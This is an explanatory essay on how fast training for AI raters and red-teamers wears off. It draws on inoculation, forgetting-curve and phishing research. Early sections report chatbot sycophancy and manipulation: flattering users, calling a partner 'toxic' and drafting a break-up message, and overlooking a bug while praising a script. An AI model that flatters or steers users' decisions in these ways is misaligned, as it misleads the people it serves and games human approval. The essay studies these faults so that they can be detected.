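# How fast training for human raters and red-teamers wears off

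## What raters and red-teamers do, and how training can lose its effect

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what the models write. A *rater* compares, scores or labels model outputs; many research papers say "annotator" instead. A *red-teamer* deliberately probes a model for harmful or faulty behaviour, before or after its release. Both often receive some training, partly on faults that are easy to miss: flattery, manipulation, and errors in otherwise competent answers. This training may lose its effect over time, for any of several reasons that an observer could easily confuse.

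### How human judgements enter a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and at this point it reproduces harmful or biased passages as readily as good ones. Developers then shape its behaviour, most commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide RLHF into three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected prompts and responses. Next, raters compare outputs for the same prompt, and their choices train a separate *reward model*, which scores any response by how much people would prefer it. Finally, an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that some methods skip the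 reward model and train on the comparisons directly. These methods depend on raters just as much.

The rater's task is small and repetitive. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common interface that shows two answers and a scale running from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. A typical contract with a data vendor might last six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration. If raters keep choosing the flattering answer during those weeks, training rewards the model for flattery.

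*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming also depend on human judgement. Red-teaming varies far more than rating does. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, of which 38 relied on people and the rest on automated attacks. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from lay people to licensed professionals. Many red-teamers are new to the work. Of the 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* (2025), all in or close to red-teaming, more than half had under a year's experience.

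One fault that raters and red-teamers look for is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answer less accurate or its advice worse. *ELEPHANT* (2025) describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to leave trash in a park that had no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the missing bins unfortunate. A person who replied pointed out that the park deliberately had no bins because they attract vermin.

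A manipulative answer steers a decision that belongs to the user. For example, someone describes a quarrel with a partner, and the chatbot calls the partner "toxic", advises a break-up and drafts the message. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, takes this pattern from an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave the riskier conversations higher approval. Komissarov attributes the effect to optimisation for approval, not to any intent in the system. The intent hardly matters to a rater, who can identify the fault from the text alone.

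Other answers are subtly wrong. A chatbot checking a student's machine-learning script might praise the structure, suggest two sensible adjustments and overlook that the script splits the data without shuffling them. The program runs and prints believable scores that may mean little. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) planted this error and others in scripts that 24 students debugged with two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% noticed no difference between the two. Similarly, evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and missed factual errors.

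Training is meant to correct for this. *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy in models, briefed its annotators on the types of failure, walked them through sample annotations and gave them feedback on pilot tasks. *MENLO* (2025), a project on native-like language quality, required annotators to score 80% on a practice test and retrained those who fell short. A passing score shows how well a rater can handle the faults the test covers on the day they take it.

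### Forgetting, drift and obsolescence

A rater who learned in March to check whether a cited paper exists may forget to do so in June. The remedy is practice in a *booster*, a later and usually shorter session that restores the effect of the earlier one.

Raters who remember all their training can still judge differently over time if their standards or attention slip, which is called *rater drift*. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports an annotator who scored an identical greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine annotators who passed their attention checks yet lost more than ten points of accuracy within a session. More training on the types of failure would do little for such raters, who need a rest or a fixed reference to check their judgments against. For a fixed reference, *Temporal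 Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends that annotators label the same small set of calibration items at the start of every batch, to reveal drift before it compounds.

Under *obsolescence*, the person stays the same but the faults they look for change. Lambert observes that different models have different patterns in their output, so a rater who learned the give-aways of one model may not find them in its successor. A booster built from last year's examples would then restore a skill that is no longer useful, and the rater would need new examples instead. In *Toss If Perishable*, Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) describe something similar among analysts who investigate computer break-ins. An analyst's knowledge of a particular tool fades when they stop using it or change employer, but they keep the ability to connect pieces of evidence. That distinction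 comes from conversations with practitioners and nobody measured it over time, but it suggests that training in how to check an answer should outlast training in what last year's bad answers looked like.

Developers can watch for all of this with *planted items*, test items with known answers that they mix unannounced into ordinary work. However, old planted items will not reveal obsolescence, because a rater can score perfectly on them and still miss the current model's faults.

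### Skill and readiness to flag

Even with planted items, a falling detection rate is ambiguous. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, resolves part of the ambiguity with two rates in place of one. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater flags by mistake. From these come two measures:

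d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *Discrimination*, d′, measures how well a person tells faulty items from sound ones. *Response bias*, c, measures how ready the person is to flag anything. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means the person is reluctant to flag.

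Just after training, a rater might flag 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones. The z values are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68 and c is 0. Two months later, the same rater flags 60% and 8%. The z values are now 0.25 and −1.41, so d′ is about 1.66 and c is about 0.58. The hit rate fell by 20 points because the rater became more reluctant to flag (higher c), while skill (d′) barely changed. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 20%, the same fall in hits would have meant a real loss of skill.

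| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Two months later | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Two months later, had false alarms not moved | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

Overall accuracy would make this change look like an improvement. If one output in ten is faulty, this rater's share of correct verdicts rises from 80% to about 89% over the two months, because most outputs are sound and the rater now wrongly flags fewer of them. But twice as many faulty outputs get through. The sensible response is to reset the rater's threshold, with feedback on missed faults or a clearer rule for when to flag. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the same distinction for models, recommending better training data when discrimination is poor and recalibration when calibration is poor. The formulas assume that evidence for a fault is normally distributed,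 with equal spread for sound and faulty outputs. They also suit flagging better than side-by-side comparison, where the rater has to pick one answer and readiness to flag has little effect.

Researchers studying misinformation have already mistaken suspicion for skill. *Inoculation*, or prebunking, warns people of a manipulation technique and shows them a weakened example before they meet the real thing. *Bad News*, a browser game based on this idea, made players rate false headlines as less reliable, which looked like success. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, list the experiments that researchers have since analysed with signal detection methods. In many of them, players became warier of headlines in general but got little or no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that, with certain mixes of headlines,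 response bias alone can produce an apparent benefit.

### Two forgetting curves

Where skill really does fade, the shape of the loss matters. *Retention* is the share of the original training gain still present at a later test, and two formulas for it recur in memory research. Under exponential forgetting,

R(t) = e^(−λt),

a person loses the same proportion of what remains in every week, and the *half-life*, the time in which the gain falls to half, is a constant, ln 2/λ. Under a power law,

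R(t) = a·t^(−b),

the same proportion goes with every *doubling* of the delay, so that loss is fast at first and then very slow.

The data behind these curves go back to the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who around 1880 learned lists of nonsense syllables and timed how long he took to relearn them. He measured the savings in effort, so a list that took 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later gave savings of 20%. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, give his savings as 58% after about twenty minutes, 34% after one day, 28% after two and 21% after 31. If his savings had kept falling by the same proportion each day as they did on the second, about 0.1% would have remained after a month. Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself and got a similar curve, except that his savings at 31 days were only 4%.

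A power curve fits Ebbinghaus's numbers well, but so does the sum of two exponentials, one quick and one slow. The rates that Murre and Dros fitted give half-lives of roughly 36 minutes and 45 days, so any single half-life depends on when the measuring starts. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, compared five formulas on 916 sets of retention data. A logarithmic curve was most often the best fit, followed closely by a straight line and an exponential in the square root of time. The power law, which once seemed the default, was the best fit least often. Their survey leaves out procedural skills such as riding a bicycle, and spotting a flawed answer is probably partly a procedural skill, so none of these formulas is guaranteed to apply to raters.

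The choice between an exponential and a power curve still affects the forecast. If a training gain is whole on day 1 and half gone on day 30, an exponential curve through those two points predicts that 6% will remain on day 120, while a power curve predicts 38%. A trainer with only those two test results cannot tell which forecast to believe.

One day after learning a list, Dros needed about 21 repetitions to master it again, down from 31 the first time. Material that a person cannot recall may still be partly retained, so a booster can be shorter than the original course.

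### Why "no longer significant" does not mean "gone"

Many follow-up studies report that training had a significant effect after two weeks but not after two months. These results don't show that the effect wore off in between, though readers tend to conclude that it did.

Researchers express a training gain as an *effect size*, d. When a study compares trained and untrained groups, d is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When the same people take a test before and after training, d is their average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Studies need more participants to detect smaller effects. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a before-and-after effect of 0.30, and they acknowledged that this was too few for an effect of 0.125. By the same calculation,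 an effect of 0.125 would need about 830.

If a course produces a gain of 0.30 and half of it survives for two months, a retest of the same 147 people will come out non-significant slightly more often than not. If only 100 of them return, as happens in long studies, the retest will miss the effect about two times in three. A non-significant retest therefore doesn't show that the benefit is gone. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the training held because a small study found no significant decline. A study is more useful if it reports the estimated effect at each date, with its margin of error, and directly tests the change between dates. Research on human evaluation does little to guard against either error. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* and found that calculations of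 the necessary sample size were exceedingly rare.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained professional raters or red-teamers, sent them back to work and measured their detection accuracy months later. Some studies come close. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) retested people five months after they had learned to spot deepfake faces. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had annotators label the same influence techniques twice, to test whether the work itself had made them better. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's unaided accuracy at judging true and false items fell over four weeks, but they had been practising with an AI assistant rather than taking a course in detection. Komissarov, who proposes inoculating people against distortion by chatbots, says the idea is empirically untested in this domain.

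Existing records are unlikely to show how fast training wears off. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets usually lack time on task and the rater's history of exposure, which are both needed to reconstruct a decline afterwards. Developers that track results on planted items may know much more than they have published. Everyone else has to start from studies of people who learned to spot something similar, such as false headlines or phishing emails, and were tested some time later.

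## Inoculation against misinformation: decay and booster sessions

Misinformation researchers have run some of the largest experiments that teach people to spot deceptive writing and test them days or weeks later. Many use inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People are warned that someone may try to mislead them, and then see a weakened example of the misleading argument. In McGuire's theory, the warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend themselves. The weakened example usually comes with a refutation that shows them how, as *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains.

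Some inoculations counter a single claim, such as that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. Others teach people to recognize a technique that can appear in a message on any subject, such as using frightening language to make up for a weak argument. Training for raters is closer to the second kind, since a flattering or manipulative answer can be about anything.

Few researchers have followed their participants for long. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, reviewed 42 studies with 42,530 participants. In 35 of those studies, researchers tested participants immediately after the lesson. Most of the evidence on decay comes from one group of psychologists, many of them at Cambridge, who also designed several of the lessons.

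### Bad News and Tetris

In the game *Bad News*, the player spreads fake news on a simulated Twitter and learns six techniques for doing so: discrediting opponents, stirring up emotion, polarising groups, impersonating others, inventing conspiracies and trolling. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) describes three experiments in which some people played this game and others played Tetris. Everyone rated the reliability of headlines, some of which used one of the six techniques.

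Participants in the first experiment rated headlines before playing the game, straight afterwards and three more times over the next three months. Those in the second experiment rated headlines before the game, straight afterwards and again two months later. The *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2020) list the average ratings for false headlines, with lower ratings meaning that the headlines seemed less reliable.

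| | Before | Straight after | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, *Bad News* | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 (3 months) |
| Experiment 1, Tetris | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 (3 months) |
| Experiment 2, *Bad News* | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 (2 months) |
| Experiment 2, Tetris | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 (2 months) |

In the first experiment, ratings fell by 0.61 among *Bad News* players and by 0.08 in the Tetris group, a difference of 0.53. Three months later the difference was still 0.53. In the second experiment, the difference shrank from about 0.42 to 0.15. This decline was statistically significant. The remaining effect was not, but with only 54 players and 56 controls left at the end, the experiment could not have reliably detected an effect that small. The best estimate is that about a third of the effect survived, with a wide margin of error.

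The two experiments differed in more than repeated testing. About 22% of participants dropped out of the first experiment and 43% out of the second. The first drew on adults of various ages from several countries, while nearly everyone who gave an age in the second was between 18 and 24. Participants were not randomly assigned to frequent or infrequent tests, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that testing preserves the effect.

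The lasting effect might also have come from people remembering their earlier answers when they rated headlines repeatedly, or from the ratio of false to real headlines, but a third experiment found that neither explained it.

### The test as practice

The likelier explanation is what memory researchers call the *testing effect*, in which people remember something better after having to retrieve or use it. A test that a researcher intends only as a measurement therefore also works as practice.

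*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) examines whether inoculation lasts longer when people are tested right after training. In the first study, 503 participants took part, and those in the trained groups watched an inoculation video. Some evaluated social media posts both immediately and 48 hours later, while others did so only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, those who had been tested immediately were better than an untrained control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.416), but those taking their first test were not (d = 0.010). A second study, with 673 participants and a game instead of the video, gave very similar results, and people who took the immediate test also remembered the lesson better.

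The lesson wore off surprisingly quickly, within two days. Because the participants were divided among several conditions, the study could have missed a small remaining effect, but the gap between the two groups is large enough that it is hard to attribute to chance. Capewell and colleagues also tested whether unrelated videos shown alongside the lesson interfered with it, and found no evidence that they did.

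A test given straight after training is also practice, so if researchers test the same people again a month later, the second result reflects both the training and that practice. Raters who start judging outputs right after a course get similar practice, so results from people who took an immediate test are probably the better guide for them. Raters who start work a month after training are more like the people who took no immediate test.

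A single round of practice delays the loss of the training's effect but does not prevent it. Players in the second *Bad News* experiment also rated headlines straight after the game, but two months later they had still lost about two-thirds of their advantage.

### Text, game and video compared

The same group then ran five larger experiments, with 11,759 participants in the United States. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) compared a written message, the *Bad News* game and a short video, and tested boosters for each. The table gives the effect of a single session compared with an untrained control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean better resistance.

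| | Straight after | 8–9 days | 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.739 (0.576 to 0.902) | 0.384 (0.209 to 0.558) | 0.281 (0.094 to 0.468) |
| Game | 0.779 (0.538 to 1.020) | 0.244 (−0.012 to 0.500) | not significant |
| Video, with an immediate test | 0.295 (0.229 to 0.361) | – | 0.230 (0.093 to 0.367) |

The written message concerned a petition that misleadingly suggests scientists disagree about global warming. Participants first read a text that stated the scientific consensus and warned them about false petitions. Later they read the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists believe that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). In the control group, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who had just read the inoculation text, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%.

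Each participant in this experiment took only one test after the training, at one of the three delays, so nobody benefited from practice. About half of the effect still remained after 8 days, and 38% after 29. Capewell and colleagues describe active rehearsal as a requirement for lasting learning, but this result suggests that some learning can last without it.

Most of the loss came early. If the effect had kept shrinking at the same rate as in the first eight days, d would have been about 0.07 by day 29, a quarter of what the researchers found. Maertens and colleagues call the curve comparable to exponential forgetting, but the results fit a loss that slows over time, much like the one Ebbinghaus found. The results also count against an older idea in inoculation research that resistance grows over the first few days after inoculation.

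The text experiment is probably an optimistic guide to rater training, because participants could do well by remembering what the message said about the consensus, the same claim that the petition later attacked. Raters usually have to find faults in answers on subjects that their course never mentioned.

*Bad News* requires something closer to that, and its effect shrank faster. After nine days, the effect was down to 31% of its initial size and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). By day 29, the control, single-session and booster groups did not differ significantly, but dropouts had left about 135 people in each group instead of the planned 220. A Bayesian analysis, which can also weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, found only weak ("anecdotal") evidence that no effect remained.

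Maertens and colleagues suggest that the text's effect lasted longer because a specific claim is easier to remember, and to recognise when it reappears, than a general technique. That is plausible, but the experiments varied the format, content and test all at once. Maertens and colleagues also cite work by Basol and colleagues in which both the text and the game taught techniques, and the text's effect wore off faster. Together, these results do not justify ranking the formats.

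### Two weeks or a month?

The video lasts thirty seconds and explains how emotional language can manipulate a reader. An earlier comparison in the series found that a version of nearly two minutes was no more effective. The researchers wrote a manipulative and a neutral social media post for each of ten news stories. Participants saw one of the two posts for each story, chosen at random, and rated how manipulative they found it. The score is a person's average rating of the manipulative posts minus their average rating of the neutral ones, so becoming equally suspicious of all posts does not raise it.

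None of the posts came from the video, so viewers had to apply the lesson to new material in a different medium. The result is encouraging for training that may become obsolete, because it shows that people can learn to recognise a technique and not just the example used to teach it.

The article's seemingly contradictory claims about how long the effect lasts come from differences in experimental design. According to the abstract, video inoculation can remain effective for a month, but according to the discussion, the video's effect lost significance within two weeks. In Study 3, separate groups took the test either straight after the video or two weeks later, so the two-week group had no earlier practice with it. In Study 5, everyone took the test straight after the video and again at about day 29. People who had watched the inoculation video only once still did better than the control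 group at that point (d = 0.230), although the researchers had predicted that they would not.

Maertens and colleagues compare these two experiments and count the immediate test as a kind of booster. Study 4, with 4,821 participants, added tests at 4, 10 and 30 days, but its figures are in a supplement and Maertens and colleagues do not base this comparison on them. Studies 3 and 5 also differ in other respects, including average age (46 and 53). The difference between their results would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the experiments by Capewell and colleagues, who varied the immediate test within a single study. The immediate test helped the participants who had been inoculated, and familiarity with the task cannot explain this, because the control group in Study 5 also took both tests.

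The claim that 78% of the video's effect survived is uncertain because it compares different samples. The initial figure of 0.295 comes from all 5,703 people who took the immediate test, while the later one comes from the 2,220 who completed every session on time. People who stay with a study for a month may be more conscientious than those who leave, and may have gained more from the video in the first place.

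In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to calling any of this "long-term", since nobody would say a vaccine was effective in the long run if it had been shown to work for 30 days. The authors replied that memory researchers use "long-term" for anything beyond a few seconds. They kept the title but added a warning that psychological inoculation generally protects less well than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner. A month of protection covers most of a six-week rating contract, but red-teamers and raters who stay for a year are well outside the range of these experiments.

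### Boosters at about day ten

In each format, some participants had a second session eight to ten days after the first and took a test at about day 29.

The booster group in the text experiment read the same message again. Three weeks later, their advantage over the control group was 0.475, compared with 0.281 for people who had read it once. The difference of 0.194 between the two trained groups was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). Some of it may reflect recency, since the booster group had last seen the message about 21 days earlier and the others about 29.

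The researchers commissioned a five-minute version of *Bad News* in which players chose three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario. The overall comparison at day 29 was not significant, so the experiment did not establish whether this version had a benefit.

The video experiment was larger, with about 444 people in each group at the end, and it compared three kinds of booster. One group watched the original video again. Another watched a "threat" video with emotional music, which warned about manipulative content but did not explain how it works. A third watched a "memory" video, which repeated the explanation without the music or the warnings. The table shows how well each group did at day 29 and the booster's effect on a quiz on the original lesson's content.

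| Second video, about day 9 | Telling manipulative from neutral posts (d, against no training) | Gain on the memory quiz (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.230 | – |
| Original video again | 0.250 | 0.331 |
| Threat reminder | 0.258 | 0.102, not significant |
| Memory booster | 0.440 | 0.273 |

Watching the same video twice had almost no more effect than watching it once, and a reminder of the threat did no better. The memory booster raised the effect to 0.440, above the 0.295 measured straight after the first video. The article does not report a direct test between the boosters, but its figures allow a rough one. On the rating scale, the memory booster group scored about 0.30 points higher than people who saw the video once, with a standard error near 0.10, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Its lead over people who watched the original video again was 0.28 points, which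 is statistically borderline after allowing for the number of possible comparisons among five groups.

Repeating this result would be useful, since all the favourable evidence for the memory booster comes from one video on one technique. The finding that simple repetition did so little is perhaps as important, because a company that replays the original course when accuracy falls may be choosing the weaker option.

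In another trial, reported in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) tried to track how the effect of *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation, changed over a month. In the version they used, players detect misleading posts and then practise on headlines with instant feedback. Each participant took one test on a random day between 0 and 30, so repeated testing could not affect the results. The effect was 0.756 for tests in the first ten days, 0.275 for days 11 to 20 and 0.311 for days 21 to 30. Only the first effect was significant.

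The report concludes that the benefit lasts up to about ten days without a booster, but its data fit equally well with an early drop followed by a plateau at around 40% of the initial effect. The trial recruited 8,525 people, but some comparisons included too few of them to show which pattern is right. Players who repeated the game at day 10 had an effect of 0.425 in the following ten days and 1.133 in the ten days after that. An effect is unlikely to more than double without further training, and the confidence interval for the larger figure runs from 0.34 to 1.93. The boosted players did not differ significantly in either period from those who had played once.

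### Memory and motivation

Maertens and colleagues explain their 2025 results with their *memory-motivation model*. McGuire's theory emphasized threat and motivation, so a faded inoculation would need a fresh warning. In the new model, motivation matters mainly because motivated people learn the lesson better. How long the effect lasts depends on how much of the lesson they remember, and a booster works by strengthening that memory.

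To test the model, the researchers quizzed participants on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. They then used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked regressions together, to measure how much of the training's effect each of these factors explained (a *mediation* analysis). In the text experiment, the effect came partly through memory and partly through motivation. In the game experiment, it came through memory, and motivation mattered only because more motivated players remembered more. In Study 5, memory and motivation together explained the whole effect of the video.

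The researchers randomly assigned which video people watched but not how well they remembered it, which is a well-known weakness of mediation analysis. Attentive people may both remember a lesson better and judge posts more carefully, so memory and judgment could be correlated even if memory had no effect on judgment.

The boosters are a better test of the model because the researchers assigned them at random, but the results support it less strongly. Compared with a single reading, a second reading of the text improved scores on the memory quiz by 0.741 but resistance to the petition by only 0.194. The short version of *Bad News* raised quiz scores by 0.538 and had no clear effect on how people rated misleading posts. In the video experiment, repeating the original raised quiz scores slightly more than the memory booster did, but only the memory booster markedly improved people's judgment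 of posts.

It seems that people can remember what a lesson contained without being much better at using it. The memory booster may have worked because it presented the same idea in a new form, while people who rewatched the identical clip only became familiar with it, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The quiz was also crude. Its reliability coefficient was low, at 0.57 in both the text and the video experiments, which means that answers to its different questions were only loosely related. A better quiz might show a closer link between memory and performance. Until then, planted items are a better way for developers to check whether raters can still find faults, because raters could do well on a quiz about the guidelines even if this ability had declined.

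The threat booster failed, but people who watched it reported no more motivation than those who had not (d = 0.019), so the experiment did not test what extra motivation would do. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the article, doubted that the video could have worked. He argued that a warning can make people want to defend themselves, but they also need some content to think through.

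### Suspicion or discrimination?

All these figures would mean less if inoculation mainly made people suspicious in general. This concern applies especially to the game experiments, because their main measure was how people rated misleading items.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis to examine studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. This method plots the share of false headlines that people catch against the share of true ones that they wrongly reject, at every level of readiness to answer "false". It separates better discrimination, which raises the curve, from greater suspicion, which only moves people along it. When the studies used comparable true and false items, the games did not improve discrimination, and players answered "false" more often to true and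 false headlines alike. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that a second team collected new data the following year and reached the same conclusion.

Supporters of inoculation have since replied with much more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without increasing response bias. Co-authors Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden also helped to develop and test inoculation lessons, and Stafford describes the 33 experiments as the proponents' own.

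Other evidence also suggests that inoculation does more than make people suspicious. In the review by Lu and colleagues, inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (d = −0.36) and real information as more credible (d = 0.20), though results varied greatly between studies. Discernment, the gap between the two kinds of rating, improved by 0.20. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an exploratory analysis of four types of climate statement. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delay (an effect of 0.11) and did not meaningfully change how they judged the other three types. General suspicion would also have made them worse at judging true statements.

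Both sides can be partly right, because a particular game could produce no gain under a strict test even though 33 experiments show a gain on average. Results also depend heavily on which true headlines a study includes. A small improvement in discrimination now seems more likely than none. The evidence for improvement is stronger for the video, because Maertens and colleagues matched each manipulative post with a neutral version of the same story and scored the difference.

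Neither analysis establishes whether suspicion and discrimination fade at the same speed, but the averages from the second *Bad News* experiment of 2021 hint that suspicion may fade faster. Straight after the game, players rated false headlines 0.50 lower than before, but they also rated real headlines 0.39 lower, so the gap had grown by only 0.11. Two months later, their ratings of real headlines had returned to their starting level, while false headlines were still 0.24 lower. The gap was now 0.22 wider than before the game, whereas in the Tetris group it had narrowed slightly.

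On these numbers, players mostly lost suspicion, and they were at least as good at telling real headlines from false ones as on the day of the game. But the experiment included few real headlines, and Maertens and colleagues warn in the supplement that this made the average unreliable. They also cite a related study in which ratings of real news rose after the game. The pattern is still worth looking for in raters. If a course leaves people too ready to flag, some decline in their hit rate over the following weeks could be a return to a sensible threshold. In that case, a booster that pushed the rate back up would do harm.

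### Recognising a technique and judging the truth

Even a real improvement in discrimination may be in judging something other than truth. In the video experiments, people judged whether a post was manipulative. Another reviewer of the 2025 article warned against confusing this with detecting misinformation, since a truthful post can also contain manipulative elements. For example, an accurate report of a disaster may use highly emotional language. Misinformation can also lack such elements, as when a false statistic appears in a dry sentence.

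*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool that alerts chatbot users to manipulation, summarises five earlier studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 participants in all. Inoculation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, but it made them better at telling true from false only when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether what they are reading is true.

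It is also uncertain whether people use the skill when nobody asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note plenty of evidence that inoculation helps people recognise a technique in a direct test, but much less that they spot it spontaneously and turn away from the content. They found only limited benefits when people encountered emotional content in a feed.

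This second problem is probably less serious for raters, who know they are supposed to look for faults, but it could affect a rater who is told to score helpfulness and doesn't expect a manipulative answer. The difference between technique and truth matters in almost any rating task. Someone who has learned to recognise flattery may mark down a warm answer that is correct, and overlook a false claim in an answer without flattery. A course on recognising manipulative style therefore cannot replace practice in checking facts, and a later test should measure the two skills separately.

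## Phishing training in workplaces

A phishing email poses as a message from a colleague, a bank or an IT department to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Many employers train staff to spot these messages, then send harmless imitations and count how many people fall for them. Spotting phishing is a closer parallel to rating than spotting false headlines is, because the employees are at work and the deceptive messages are rare, designed to look genuine and mixed in with ordinary ones. A rater who reads two hundred sound answers and one that subtly flatters the user is in much the same position.

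Unlike clerks, who have to deal with the emails they receive, raters are there to judge text. The effects of phishing training seem to last for months when researchers announce a test and ask people to sort screenshots of emails, but training seems to help very little when employers send fake emails unannounced.

### Announced tests

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied a German state office for land surveys and property records. All of its roughly 2,200 employees had to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial, part of which covered phishing. Instructors explained how to find the real address behind a link, then showed examples and asked the audience whether each was genuine and why. In all, 409 employees took a voluntary online test, some before the tutorial and the rest at various times after it. They judged 20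 screenshots, half of them phishing. A different group took the test on each date, so nobody in the table below had practised on an earlier test.

| Time of test | People | d′ | Share of the gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.46 | 34% |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months, no reminder | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

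Employees caught 62% of phishing emails before the tutorial and 80% immediately after it. Their response bias did not change significantly, so they had become better at telling phishing from genuine mail, not just more suspicious of all email.

Most likely, about half of the training's benefit was gone within four months and about a third remained after a year. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect had worn off by six months, because d′ was significantly above the starting level at four months (p = 0.034) but not at six (p = 0.123) or eight (p = 0.155). But the four-month and six-month groups differ by only 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.24, so the scores do not show a drop between those months. At six months, the true gain could have been anything from zero to three-quarters of the original. Pooling the 127 people who took the test at six, eight or twelve months without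 a reminder gives a remaining gain of about 0.35, roughly two standard errors above zero.

Even the early loss is somewhat uncertain, because the groups being compared may have differed from the start. The employees tested before and right after the tutorial had missed the main round in October and were in late sessions, while those tested later had attended in October. The office assigned people to groups at random within the October round and within the late sessions, but not across the two.

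In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues tried to find when, between four and six months, the effect of training wears off. They gave students a similar course online, which took 108 minutes on average and required them to pass exercises after every chapter. The students' d′ rose from 1.28 to 2.66 and was still 2.47 five months later, so they kept 86% of the gain. Berens and colleagues therefore advise waiting until nearly six months before a reminder. But this advice rests on only 16 of the original 46 students, because the researchers couldn't use the others' results. There was no comparison group, and the students judged the same screenshots all three times. The test straight after the course also gave them practice, which in experiments by Capewell and colleagues determined whether the effect of an inoculation lasted even two days.

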